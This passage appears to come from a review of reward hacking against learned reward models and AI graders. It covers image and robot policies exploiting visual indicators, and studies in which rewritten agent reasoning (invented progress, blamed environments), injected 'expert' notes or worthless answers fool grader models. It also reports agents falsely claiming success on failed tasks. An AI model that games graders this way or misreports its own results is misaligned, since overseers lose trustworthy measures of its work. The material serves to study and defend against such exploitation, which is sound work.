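This worked well for many prompts. The original generator had never produced a correct image for "a dolphin riding a bike", but training on many prompts at once made such images much more faithful. Nearly all images also became more cartoon-like, and one of the researchers' guesses was that LLaVA recognises simple cartoons more easily. But when the prompts asked for a specific number of animals, the generator learned to write the number into the picture. One image had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. The lettering misled LLaVA about the count, a weakness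 that earlier research had called a typographic attack.

Black and colleagues knew of no general way to prevent this kind of exploitation. For their other comparisons, they inspected the saved versions of each model and picked the last one before the images began to deteriorate. This method requires a person who can see the deterioration, which is easy when the word "turtles" is misspelt but harder when an error looks right.

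The problem persists with newer systems. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that some reward models encourage garbled text that nobody requested. Its remedy is to add a reward for each known failure. One reward checks each image for malformed text. Another addresses gradual drift by comparing the image with one that the original, frozen generator made from the same prompt. Like masking, this works only for failures that developers have already noticed.

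The problem extends beyond rewards that check an image against its prompt. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined these rewards alongside rewards for beauty and human preference. In every setting, the generator began producing images with unrealistic visual flaws that still received high scores. Adding a reward aimed at these flaws made the images more realistic and reduced the exploitation.

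### Robots that opened the wrong drawer

Robot reward models usually receive camera frames and an instruction, and estimate either progress or the chance of success. The indicators of success are physical, such as a gripper near its target or an object in motion. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained on robotics data, gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel, not clearly placed on it. The model gave only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer.

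Such errors matter more once a policy trains on the scores. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which introduces a reward model of the same name, compared the success that reward models predicted with true success. General-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini mostly failed because policies found behaviour that raised the predicted progress without completing the task. All the models tested, including SOLE-R1, sometimes gave moderate scores for proximity or alignment alone. SOLE-R1 more often failed because its rewards were too flat or noisy to learn from, even though it correctly identified the robot's attempts as unsuccessful.

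A stricter pass mark can remove some false positives. *VLAW* (2026), which presents a method for training robot policies, found that its reward model passed too many failures when asked for a plain yes or no. Accepting an attempt only when the model gave the word "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced false positives. This helps if the model tends to give "yes" a lower probability for failures than for successes.

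Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, studied a failure that scores almost as high as success. They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, but in some attempts it opened the upper drawer instead. They call this a wrong-object failure. It still involves a moving drawer, which normally accompanies success at this task.

Their main reward model was Robometer, which receives eight frames of the attempt and estimates the probability that it has succeeded by the last frame. They trained one policy on these estimates and, for comparison, another on the simulator's measure of completion. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

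| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Simulator's completion measure | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

A developer who watched only the success rate would have seen training work as intended. The usual accuracy test also looked good, since Robometer's AUROC for successes against all failures was 0.850. Against wrong-object failures alone it was 0.539, close to guessing. The overall figure is an average of the AUROCs for the different sorts of failure, weighted by how common each is. Wrong-object attempts made up about 17% of failures, and most of the others made little progress and were easy to recognise:

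0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

The easy failures therefore masked the hard ones, and a higher pass mark would not have helped much, because the wrong-object failures scored 0.61 on average and the successes 0.64.

Luo and colleagues explain the joint rise by the formula for the best policy under a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

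Here r is the attempt's score and β is the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if and only if its average score exceeds the average of the attempts it competes with. In the drawer task, each outcome competes with all attempts, which averaged 0.32. Successes and wrong-object failures both averaged far above that.

The reported averages imply that the remaining failures scored about 0.18. As a rough calculation, if every attempt scored exactly the average for its outcome and β were 1, successes would rise from 17% to 23% and wrong-object failures from 14% to 18%, both at the expense of the remaining failures. Wrong-object failures can therefore become more common even if the reward model scores opening the wrong drawer below opening the right one, as long as it scores opening no drawer lower still. If wrong-object attempts get the highest scores,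 however, strong optimisation can make them displace successes, as Luo and colleagues saw in two runs of a simplified training method.

The explanation also correctly predicted the results of a second task, where a robot had to stack a bright red cube and not a similar decoy. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so it sometimes stacked the decoy instead of the target. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from one of the two positions, regardless of which cube was there. When the decoy was in the favoured position, training raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%. When the researchers swapped the cubes, training eliminated these errors and raised success to 88%.

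A developer can apply the rule before any training because it needs only attempts by the starting policy. Luo and colleagues ran the starting policy 120 to 512 times, sorted the attempts by outcome and compared the average scores. The rule gave the right answer in all nine of their studies, though they made two of the predictions after training. To sort the attempts into categories, someone must already have thought of the wrong-object failure.

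Their repair resembles the black patch over a scoreboard. After each simulated attempt, they moved every object not named in the instruction back to its original place, rendered the frames again and gave them to Robometer. In these frames, the upper drawer never moved. Success then rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, almost the same as with the simulator's own measure. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from hiding the other objects' movement.

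A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved, failed in the drawer task because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers. The re-rendering method tolerates more incidental movement, but it needs a simulator that can move objects back. The trained policies can still run on real hardware. In 120 trials per condition on a real robot arm, the starting policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, compared with 24.2% after training on the original Robometer scores and 10.8% after training on the re-rendered scores. The two trained policies had similar success rates, 17.5% and 18.3% respectively.

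### Application screens

In desktop applications, the indicator can be a menu entry or an open window. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) describes a grader that inspects the application itself before giving a verdict. In one case, an agent had to mirror a figure in the image editor GIMP. The grader found an entry for the flip in the undo history and passed the attempt, although the agent had not saved the image and the save dialog was still open.

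The undo entry correctly showed that the flip had taken place, but the grader was wrong to count an unsaved edit as success. Its stated reason was that the task did not mention saving. According to the paper, a request to edit an image normally requires a saved result. Screen elements can also lead a grader to fail a correct attempt, as happened in the video player VLC when the grader mistook controls that appear only briefly for a sign that the video was not in full-screen mode.

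A brief search of the literature found no documented case of a policy that learned to trigger a progress bar or a confirmation pop-up to earn reward. The false "updated" display in LiveUIBench shows that such indicators can be wrong, but that case came from a benchmark, not from training. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence of safety, because a policy that exploited a pop-up would look like one that had learned the task unless someone separately checked the application's state.

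Sun and colleagues found that graders of computer-use agents pass failed attempts far more often than they reject successful ones. But these graders saw the agent's written statements as well as the screenshots, so the screenshots alone can't explain the leniency.

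## Language-model graders that believe the agent's report

*Gaming the Judge* isolates the effect of the agent's written statements by changing only those statements in the record.

The researchers first ran a trial on 50 web tasks. They built two agents on GPT-5-mini, instructing one to describe the problems it met and the other to use confident language and present problems as minor. Both agents completed almost the same share of the tasks, but two graders, GLM-4.1V and GPT-4o, overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 percentage points, respectively. Because instructions about tone can also change what an agent does, the researchers used finished recordings for the main experiment.

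### Rewriting only the reasoning

They collected 800 recordings of agents attempting 659 web tasks, such as booking, shopping and looking up information. Claude Sonnet 4 then rewrote the chain of thought in the failed attempts. At each step it could use only what had happened so far, and it had to end the passage by naming the exact action that followed. The grader still saw every original screenshot and action, so only the rewritten text could systematically change its verdicts.

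The rewriting took five forms. In the example below, the agent is about to type "men's black dress shoes" into a shop's search box.

| Form of rewriting | What it adds | Rewritten reasoning in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Competence boosting | A confident tone | Typing the query is a decisive step |
| Reflective reasoning | Signs of slow, careful thought | A broad query should come first, with refinements later |
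| Progress fabrication | Invented achievements | The search is already showing the right shoes |
| Environment blaming | Invented faults in the website | The page is loading slowly and inconsistently |
| Task reinterpretation | A different goal | The search is meant to give an overview of the shop's stock |

Competence boosting and reflective reasoning change only the style, while the other three add misleading content.

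For 300 recordings, the researchers used expert labels from AgentRewardBench, an existing collection of web-agent attempts. GPT-5 labelled the other 500, and its labels matched one person's judgments on all 50 tasks the researchers checked. But the scores of two other models on the same 50 tasks imply that no more than four of the attempts had succeeded. The check is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 recognises failures, which matters most for this experiment, but weak evidence that it recognises successes.

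### Percentages and percentage points

Nine vision-language models served as graders. Their published error rates imply that the test set had 440 successes and 360 failures. With the original text, GPT-4o passed 105 of the 360 failures, a false-positive rate of 29.2%. When the text described invented progress, the rate rose by 27.3 percentage points to about 56.5%.

According to the paper's summary, false-positive rates rose by up to 90%. This is a relative increase (27.3 divided by 29.2 is about 0.94), not a rise of 90 percentage points. Relative figures also make the most accurate graders look the most vulnerable, because their original false-positive rates are low.

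| Grader and form of rewriting | Original false-positive rate | Rise in percentage points | Relative rise | Rate after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, progress fabrication | 29.2% | 27.3 | 94% | 56.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, environment blaming | 15.6% | 7.8 | 50% | 23.4% |
| o4-mini, environment blaming | 6.4% | 7.5 | 117% | 13.9% |

The paper also gives a flip rate, the share of rejected attempts that a grader passes after the rewriting. GPT-4o's flip rate for invented progress was 41.8%. This is higher than 27.3 because the flip rate excludes the 105 failures that GPT-4o had passed from the start.

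Fabricated progress raised false-positive rates the most, by 20 to 30 points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. Changes of style alone typically added 5 to 10 points, and reflective reasoning had the least effect. A grader's performance on the original records didn't predict how well it would resist manipulation. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had almost identical F1 scores, which combine recall with precision (the share of passed attempts that really succeeded), but fabricated progress added 27 points to GPT-4o's false-positive rate and only about 7.5 to Claude's.

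To test whether the graders couldn't read the screenshots well enough to contradict the text, the researchers replaced each screenshot with a written caption. Invented progress still raised GPT-4o's false-positive rate by 17.5 points, so poor reading of images can explain only part of the effect.

### How the verdicts went wrong

The researchers read cases in which a correct "failure" had turned into a "success" and found four recurring errors:

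- The grader accepted the explanation over the evidence, as in the hotel search.
- The grader changed the task. One agent had to find the highest price paid for a high-rise apartment in San Francisco's Mission Bay in 2021. It found a $1.08 billion sale, recognised that the property was an office complex, and asked whether to continue. Claude Sonnet 4 passed the attempt once the reasoning sounded confident and methodical.
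- The grader took effort for completion. An agent had reviewed only some of the relevant search results, but its rewritten reasoning stressed how systematically it had explored them.
- The grader accepted an excuse. An agent that failed to identify a hotel sent a contact form instead, and the new text blamed login problems and the limits of the website.

The apartment case came from competence boosting, whose instructions forbade new factual claims, so a grader that checked the agent's claims one by one might have found nothing false. The grader also had to check whether the record contained the price the user wanted.

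### What this does to a success rate

Suppose an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts, and its grader has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 25%. The grader passes 32 successes and 15 failures, so the judged success rate is 47%. If more persuasive reports raise the false-positive rate to 50%, the grader passes 30 failures and the judged success rate rises to 62%, though the agent still completes only 40 tasks. The average reward for a failed attempt doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, so training would tend to reinforce such reports.

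### Warnings, rubrics, votes and longer reasoning

The simplest remedy is to warn graders not to trust the agent's thoughts blindly. The researchers added this warning to the prompt and told graders to base their verdict on the actions and screenshots. This prompt reduced the rise caused by invented progress from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o, from about 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and from 36 to 32 for Pixtral-12B.

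Developers already use such warnings. A prompt in *MMG2Skill* (2026), a study of agents that learn skills from guides, instructs the evaluating model to treat a "done" signal as the agent's own claim, not as proof. It calls for similar caution about "cannot finish", since some tasks really are impossible, and allows the verdict "uncertain".

The researchers also tried a rubric method called WebJudge, in which the grader lists the task's key points and then checks each one. This helped some graders, but less consistently than the warning. With either remedy, invented progress still raised several graders' false-positive rates by more than 10 points.

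Next they had graders judge the same record several times and took the majority verdict. Increasing the number of votes from 4 to 32 reduced GPT-4o's rise under invented progress from 93% to 84%. These figures appear to be relative to GPT-4o's original rate of 29%. If so, the rise fell from about 27 percentage points to 24.5, for eight times as many judgments. Extra votes do not cancel an error they all share, as with the camera angle that misled the robot hand's evaluators. Voting helped more against a confident tone, where GPT-4o's relative rise fell from 23% to 15%.

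Longer reasoning also helped, up to a point. When Claude Sonnet 4 could reason for 8,000 tokens (word fragments) instead of 1,000, its relative rise under invented progress fell from 36% to 22%. The benefit against a confident tone shrank at larger token budgets.

Further changes to the wording of the prompt may not help much. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes six rounds of adjusting a grader that rated the code in 54 software directories. Four rewrites of the rubric did not make the grader match the reference ratings more often. Asking for the reasons before the score then raised exact matches from 42.6% to 51.9%. The gain was only five directories over the previous round and three over the original prompt, and another model had supplied most of the reference ratings. *Gaming the Judge* already had its graders give reasons first, so this change would not have helped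 there.

A trained policy might learn methods beyond the five forms of rewriting. The researchers mention trigger words that exploit quirks of a grader, and earlier work in which models earned reward by writing that they had followed all instructions.

### Stricter or more discerning

A strong warning, or removing the reasoning text, cut flip rates by up to 30 to 40% in relative terms, but also lowered recall by 10 to 20 points, meaning graders rejected more real successes. The researchers conclude that such remedies mostly make the grader stricter and do little to help it tell real progress from invented progress.

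A rough calculation shows that stricter grading alone could produce the benefit of the warning. Suppose GPT-4o gives every attempt a hidden score and passes those above a fixed bar, and that the scores of successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width. Its recall of 92% and false-positive rate of 29% determine the distance between the curves. Rewriting the failures to include invented progress raises the false-positive rate to 56.5%, which determines how far their scores move up. If the bar is raised until rewriting adds only 18 points to the false-positive rate, recall drops to 73%. This loss of about 19 points is within the range the researchers report.

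A stricter grader can also make the judged success rate look right again. In the earlier example, a recall of 65% and a false-positive rate of 35% would return the judged rate to 47%, but 21 of every 47 passes would be failed attempts, compared with 15 before the reports became more persuasive.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same trade-off when the developer explicitly chooses how many grading methods must approve an attempt. The study applied six methods to 931 attempts at smartphone tasks. Passing an attempt when at least three methods approved it gave 90.0% precision and 93.3% recall. Requiring five approvals raised precision to 95.1% but lowered recall to 67.4%.

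A developer can check whether a grader detects faults or is merely strict by comparing its verdicts on each faulty attempt and on a correct one that is otherwise the same. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) did this with a simulated customer-support desk. A scripted agent followed the correct procedure, and a program inserted a single fault into some copies of its runs, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. For four kinds of fault that left the final reply unchanged, a 14-billion-parameter model that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the kind. It flagged the correct versions just as often, so it was not detecting these faults.

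The same model did much better when it saw every step and was told to check each one. It flagged every fault of those four kinds and none of 100 correct runs. It still rarely checked what the agent told the customer. Mohammadi had added one of four invented promises to some replies. The model always flagged one of these promises but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 cases. Taking a majority vote of three judgments did not measurably improve the results.

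### The price of removing the reasoning

Removing the agent's reasoning from the record prevents this way of misleading the grader. In *Gaming the Judge*, however, it also lowered recall by up to 13 points, with the largest drop for o4-mini, whose original recall was 80%. Precision did not improve substantially, as it should have if the graders had only become stricter, since they would have passed fewer failures too. The reasoning had probably helped them understand what the agent was trying to do with each click.

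These losses come from text that nobody tried to make misleading, and the text may become less informative once a policy trains on the grader's verdicts.

How much accuracy a grader loses without the agent's reasoning also depends on what else it is given. When Wang and colleagues added the reasoning to three screenshots, accuracy rose by 1.6 points for GPT-5-mini and not at all for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. When GPT-5-mini also had a text description of the elements on the screen, the reasoning added 3.2 points. Their best grader received 48 screenshots and no reasoning, and was right 90.9% of the time. The people who labelled these attempts had read the agent's reasoning, which should have favoured graders that received it too, so the true benefit may be smaller.

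### False reports without any rewriting

Agents also write false reports when nobody has asked them to mislead, as Smyth and colleagues found in file reviews. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often this happens on two benchmarks that check the result independently of the agent's account.

The first, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Of 9,876 attempts by agents from eight model families, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted these failures by word patterns in the agent's last message. Phrases such as "has been" and "successfully" counted as claims of success, and phrases such as "I cannot" as admissions of failure. By this rule, 616 failures (36%) were false successes and 753 (44%) were honest failures. In the remaining 361, the message matched both patterns or neither.

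The share of failures that agents reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It was 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks, but 3% in the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer can also check the system. Independent checking may discourage false reports, but a single domain with 15 false reports can't establish this.

In AppWorld, agents operate personal apps such as email and payments through code. When they finish, they write "success" or "fail" into a database field, so Advani did not need word patterns to identify which outcome they claimed. Agents wrote "success" in 1,425 (76%) of the 1,879 failed attempts that had an entry. This figure excludes agents that stopped without writing anything and two agent designs that always wrote "success". The underlying models were old, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.

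Advani then asked five graders to judge about 300 of the tau2-bench conversations. The table gives the AUROC for telling false successes from real ones under four of the conditions. The task specification lists the actions the agent should have taken.

| Grader | Whole conversation | Closing message removed | All agent messages removed | Task specification added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
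| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | Not tested |

No setting exceeded 0.65, including those that added a checklist or an instruction to go through the conversation turn by turn. Advani attributes this to the confident closing messages, but the graders remained close to guessing without them, so the messages can't be the main reason. Even with the task specification, the graders apparently could not work out from the conversation whether the agent had made the right change.

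As further evidence for the role of confident language, Advani reports that graders rated honest failures as much more likely to have failed than false successes. This is partly reasonable, since an agent's admission that it couldn't do the task is good evidence of failure. The prompts may also have limited the graders, because they allowed only a verdict and a confidence level on a single line, which left models without built-in reasoning no room to work through the record.

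### A simple classifier and its limits

Advani also trained classifiers that count words and pairs of words, giving more weight to the rarer ones. One of them reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks outside its training data. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of attempts, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best language-model grader. Half of its alarms were false. It took about a millisecond per attempt, while a language-model grader took about four seconds.

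But the classifier also relies on surface signs. Its most influential features included "has been" and "successfully", which also appear in the labelling rule. By definition, every false success contains such a phrase, whereas a real success need not. The signal is not confined to those phrases, since Advani found that removing the 30 most influential features lowered the AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.939, and that a classifier trained without the closing message still reached 0.924. However, the feature-removal test allowed the same task to appear in the training and test data, so the classifier could have learned which tasks agents usually fail.

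The classifier also depends heavily on the domain it was trained on. It averaged 0.67 when trained on airline conversations and tested on shop conversations, or the reverse. A simpler version reached 0.83 after seeing 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain.

On AppWorld, the classifier scored 0.95 by reading the sequence of operations, compared with 0.54 for the best grader. Every attempt in this test had failed, so the two scores measure different abilities. The classifier had learned to separate agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure. The graders had to judge whether the task was complete, and a perfect grader would have answered "no" every time and scored 0.5.

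In a final test, GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures as confident claims of success. This changed the classifier's verdict in 20% of cases and the verdicts of two language-model graders in 24%, and Advani concludes that they are similarly vulnerable. But the rewriting had turned all 50 attempts into false successes, so the classifier was right to change its verdict to "false success", and it did so for only 10 of them. Advani recommends using the classifier to choose attempts for human review. This is safer than using its score as a reward, because a policy could learn to avoid the words that the classifier relies on.

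### Newer graders

Most of the graders in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, and results with later models are more mixed. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) tested whether an agent's ordinary closing message misleads graders of code. Li randomized whether the graders saw the message and measured how often they accepted code that had failed its tests. The message changed this rate by −1.47 percentage points for a Gemini model, −0.49 for GPT-5 mini and +0.61 for GPT-6 Sol, but none of these changes was statistically significant.

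This is reassuring for ordinary messages when the grader can read the work itself, but it does not cover messages that a policy has learned to write because they raise its reward. Li also found that graders accepted more failed code from more capable agents, even after accounting for task difficulty. An error rate measured on one agent may therefore underestimate the rate for a more capable successor.

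Some recent graders are strict even when they see the agent's reasoning. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), general-purpose language models judged 292 web attempts, of which 32% had succeeded. The models' precision was 77 to 89%, and their recall was 35 to 65%. These figures imply that the models passed at most about 9% of the failed attempts but missed at least a third of the successful ones.

Graders make many mistakes even when the record contains no claims by an agent. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of people working on computers. Each person did two similar tasks, and swapping the instructions between them produced examples of competent-looking work that did not satisfy the request. On a difficult subset, GPT-5.5 had a recall of 71.8% and a false-positive rate of 10.0%. The corresponding figures were 76.7% and 24.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, and 93.8%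 and 38.5% for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, which received the record in a single request. Removing the agent's text would therefore not be enough to make these graders reliable.

Newer models can also accept a false statement after they have found the truth. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four graders that could inspect files and databases, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They added a sentence saying that an expert had already reviewed the attempt and giving a verdict opposite to the grader's own. This overturned up to 40% of the graders' correct verdicts. In one case, the grader confirmed that all 200 rows had reached a new database, then failed the attempt because of the added sentence.

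In 67 to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models, the grader investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. The note came from a supposed expert, so it probably influenced the graders more than an agent's own claim would. When the researchers placed the note in the middle of the record as if the agent had written it, the effect was about half as large. Simple countermeasures reduced the harmful reversals but didn't eliminate them, and also made graders ignore some notes that would have corrected a wrong verdict.

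## Testing a reward model before it is used

Accuracy on ordinary recordings can't show whether a reward model relies on an indicator, because the indicator and success nearly always appear together there. A developer can find out before training by making cases where only one of them is present. The developer first lists the indicators, then measures how much each one moves the score, looks for any that the list missed, and finally estimates which weakness the policy would learn to exploit first.

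### Listing the indicators

The developer lists the indicators of success that appear in the reward model's exact input, after any cropping or shortening, because nothing else can influence the score. For a grader of computer tasks, the list might include confirmation messages, progress bars, a file named "final_report", the agent's closing statement, the tone of its reasoning and the length of the recording. Next to each entry, the developer notes whether the agent can produce it at will or only the environment can.

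The developer also notes what in the input would contradict a false indicator, though sometimes nothing would. In Mohammadi's customer-support experiment, issuing a refund without the required eligibility check did not change the final reply. A model that read only the request and the reply therefore received the same text for the faulty run and the correct one, and it gave both the same verdict in all 151 such pairs. The developer counts these cases separately because they show that the grader lacked evidence, not that it gave the indicator more weight than the evidence.

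Each entry also needs several versions. A test that used only one of Mohammadi's four invented promises could have measured the step-checking model's detection rate as 100% or close to zero, depending on the promise.

### Four cells

A crossed test of one indicator sorts cases into four cells, by whether the task succeeded and whether the indicator is present. Each cell holds the same number of cases, so success and the indicator vary independently. The table gives an invented example with 200 cases per cell, in which the reward model grades hotel bookings and the indicator is the message "Booking confirmed".

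| | Passed with the message | Passed without the message | Effect of the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 196 of 200 (98%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 53 points |
| Real failures | 130 of 200 (65%) | 4 of 200 (2%) | 63 points |
| Effect of success | 33 points | 43 points | |

When the message stays the same, the pass rate is on average 38 percentage points higher for successes than for failures. Changing the message while the outcome stays the same shifts the pass rate by an average of 58 points, so the message influences this grader more than whether the booking succeeded.

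Yet the grader would do well on an ordinary test. Suppose 1,000 recordings are split evenly between successes and failures, and the message matches the outcome in 97% of each group. Only 15 successes then lack the message, and only 15 failures show it. The grader judges 96% of these recordings correctly and has a false-positive rate of 4%, but its accuracy on the crossed test is 69%. The crossed test's cell for failures with the message matters most for training, because a policy that learns to trigger the message in every failed attempt raises the false-positive rate to the 65% found in that cell.

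For a fitted network, average scores replace pass rates. Adding a constant to every score changes neither effect, but the scale of the scores is arbitrary, so the useful figure is the ratio of the indicator's effect to the effect of success itself. In the example, this is 58 to 38, or about 1.5. A reward model that ignored the indicator would have a ratio of zero.

All four cells are necessary because a grader can do well in some of them without telling success from failure. An 8-billion-parameter model in Mohammadi's test caught 99% of the faults, but only because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) tested programs that check answers. One validator accepted none of 80 incorrect tool calls, but it had failed to parse any of them, so the result gave no evidence that it could recognise a wrong call. Ray recommends reporting the false-positive rate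 together with the share of all cases that the checker accepts and the share that it can parse.

It also helps to build test cases in pairs that differ only in the outcome or only in the indicator. Otherwise one group of cases may contain easier tasks than another. When Mohammadi's model was given only the request and the reply, it flagged 84% of the faults that changed the outcome for the customer. But it also flagged many of the correct runs that the program had altered to create those faults. Subtracting its flag rate on the correct runs left 39 points. For faults that did not change the outcome, the same subtraction reduced the flag rate from 45% to 5 points.

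The number of test cases needed depends on the false-positive rate the developer can tolerate. Suppose the policy will at first succeed in 10 of 100 attempts, the grader passes 9 of those, and the developer wants at least nine in ten passes to be real. The grader can then pass at most 1 of the 90 failures, a rate of 1.1%. Even if it passed none of 200 failed attempts in testing, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate would extend to 1.8%. It would have to pass none of about 330 to bring that upper limit down to 1.1%.

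### Making the rare cells

Successes without the indicator and failures with it are rare in ordinary recordings, but a developer can make them from common cases.

| Starting case | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Failure with no success message | Edit the display to show the message | Failure with the indicator |
| Failure with an honest report | Rewrite the report as a claim of success | Failure with the indicator |
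| Success with a true claim | Undo the work after the claim, for example by cancelling the booking | Failure with the indicator |
| Success with a true claim | Delete the claim, or make the agent report a failure | Success without the indicator |

If the developer undoes the work, the grader needs evidence collected afterwards, such as a new screenshot of the bookings page, because with only the old recording its input would be the same as for a real success. For the last row, rewriting a finished recording is safer than telling the agent to report a failure, because the instruction may also change what the agent does. A missing claim and a false admission of failure need separate tests, since a grader may penalize one and not the other.

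Edits can leave traces that affect the score on their own. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, point out that a grey square hides part of a picture but also adds new edges and colours. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, therefore changed the internal state of their games and let the game program draw the picture. The equivalent for a web application is to have a test copy of the site display the message, instead of pasting the message into a screenshot.

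Rewritten text has the same problem, because a language model told to change one thing usually changes others. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by rewriting twice. To measure an attribute's effect, it has a language model remove the attribute and then put it back, and compares the scores of the two rewrites. Because both texts have been through the rewriter, its side effects tend to cancel.

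Researchers tested the double-rewrite method on film reviews, adding typing errors only to those that began with a vowel. In one example, the original review began with a vowel and scored −7.6, while a rewrite that began with a consonant scored −5.6. This suggests that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but the rewriter had also corrected the typing errors. When it changed the opening back to a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so the true effect in this example was zero. Across the whole test, comparing originals with single rewrites gave a larger false effect the more errors the researchers added, while the double rewrite gave an effect near zero.

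The same method can measure how much a confident claim adds to a grader's score. It assumes that the rewriter makes the same kinds of unintended changes in both directions, and that these changes add to the score separately from the attribute. A rewriter that made every claim of success longer and every admission of failure shorter would break the first assumption, so the developer should read a sample of the rewrites and compare their lengths. The method is cheap enough to use on large datasets, as Reber and colleagues spent roughly $60 rewriting about 25,000 film reviews twice.

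### What attribution maps can add

The crossed test covers only the indicators on the list. Attribution maps, such as the occlusion maps that Michaud and colleagues made for Seaquest, mark the parts of an input that influenced the output and can help identify indicators to add.

Greydanus and colleagues showed that saliency maps can expose a shortcut. They added pixels to the top of Atari frames that encoded the move an expert would most likely make, and trained agents that could rely on this hint. Non-experts who saw the maps could detect agents that played well for the wrong reasons. However, the hint was a visible mark in a fixed place, which is the easiest case for a map.

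Atrey and colleagues tested whether a map also shows how an agent depends on what it highlights. They trained an agent to play Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, and found that the displayed score was often as prominent in the maps as the agent's own figure. They then changed the displayed score in four ways:

- They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number between 1 and 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
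- They fixed it at one value for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

All four changes affected the agent's average points over 50 games each, usually because the agent died early, and some did much more damage than others. But in every case, the brightness of the maps over the score closely followed its pattern in the unedited game. For maps made by hiding whole objects, the correlation between the change in points and the change in brightness was only 0.04 to 0.27.

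A map of this kind measures how the output changes when someone hides or blurs the score, not how it would change if the score were false. The Amidar agent was a policy, not a reward model, so the size of the effects may not carry over. The limitation still applies, because the danger to a reward model is a false display rather than a blurred one. Atrey and colleagues also reviewed 11 papers that used maps to explain agents' behaviour, and found that experiments supported only 3 of the papers' 46 claims.

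Maps are even less useful for revealing an indicator that nobody suspects. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on a false signal, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray. To confirm the reliance, they added the signal to images that the classifier had placed in other categories and measured how many moved to the signal's category. They considered a classifier reliant if more than 85% moved and normal if fewer than 10% did. The flip rate in *Gaming the Judge* is a similar measure.

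In one study, 200 people judged an image classifier with one of three kinds of explanation or none. When they did not know which false signal to look for, no kind of explanation helped them find it. When they did know, only a method that tests for a concept the user names helped, and only if the signal was visible. In separate measurements, attribution maps sometimes highlighted the signal in classifiers that did not use it.

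Developers can look inside a language reward model instead of at its input, but a component's contribution to the score can still differ from its causal effect on the score. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) examined two open reward models with 64 internal components each. It ranked the components by how much each contributed to the final score, and again by how far the score moved when a component's activity on a preferred answer was replaced with its activity on a rejected one. The two rankings had an average correlation of −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The test was small, with one pair of answers in each of three categories. Calculating the contributions is less reliable but much faster, taking about 10 seconds per pair compared with about 30 minutes for the replacements.

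A map is therefore most useful for finding a possible indicator, which the developer then adds to the list and tests, as Michaud and colleagues did with the Seaquest score.

### Predicting which weakness a policy will find

The crossed test may turn up several weaknesses, and a policy will not necessarily exploit the one with the highest false-positive rate. It first has to produce the pattern by chance, since training can reinforce only what the policy already does. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a quantity they call exposure:

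exposure = responses per training step × share that show the pattern × share of those that the grader accepts

This is the number of rewarded responses of that kind that the developer should expect in each step at the start of training.

They trained a small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on mathematics problems that have whole-number answers. The only reward came from a language-model grader that compared each answer with a reference answer. From earlier research they took 14 kinds of worthless answer that such graders sometimes accept, including a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" and various statements that the answer is correct. Their audit had three steps:

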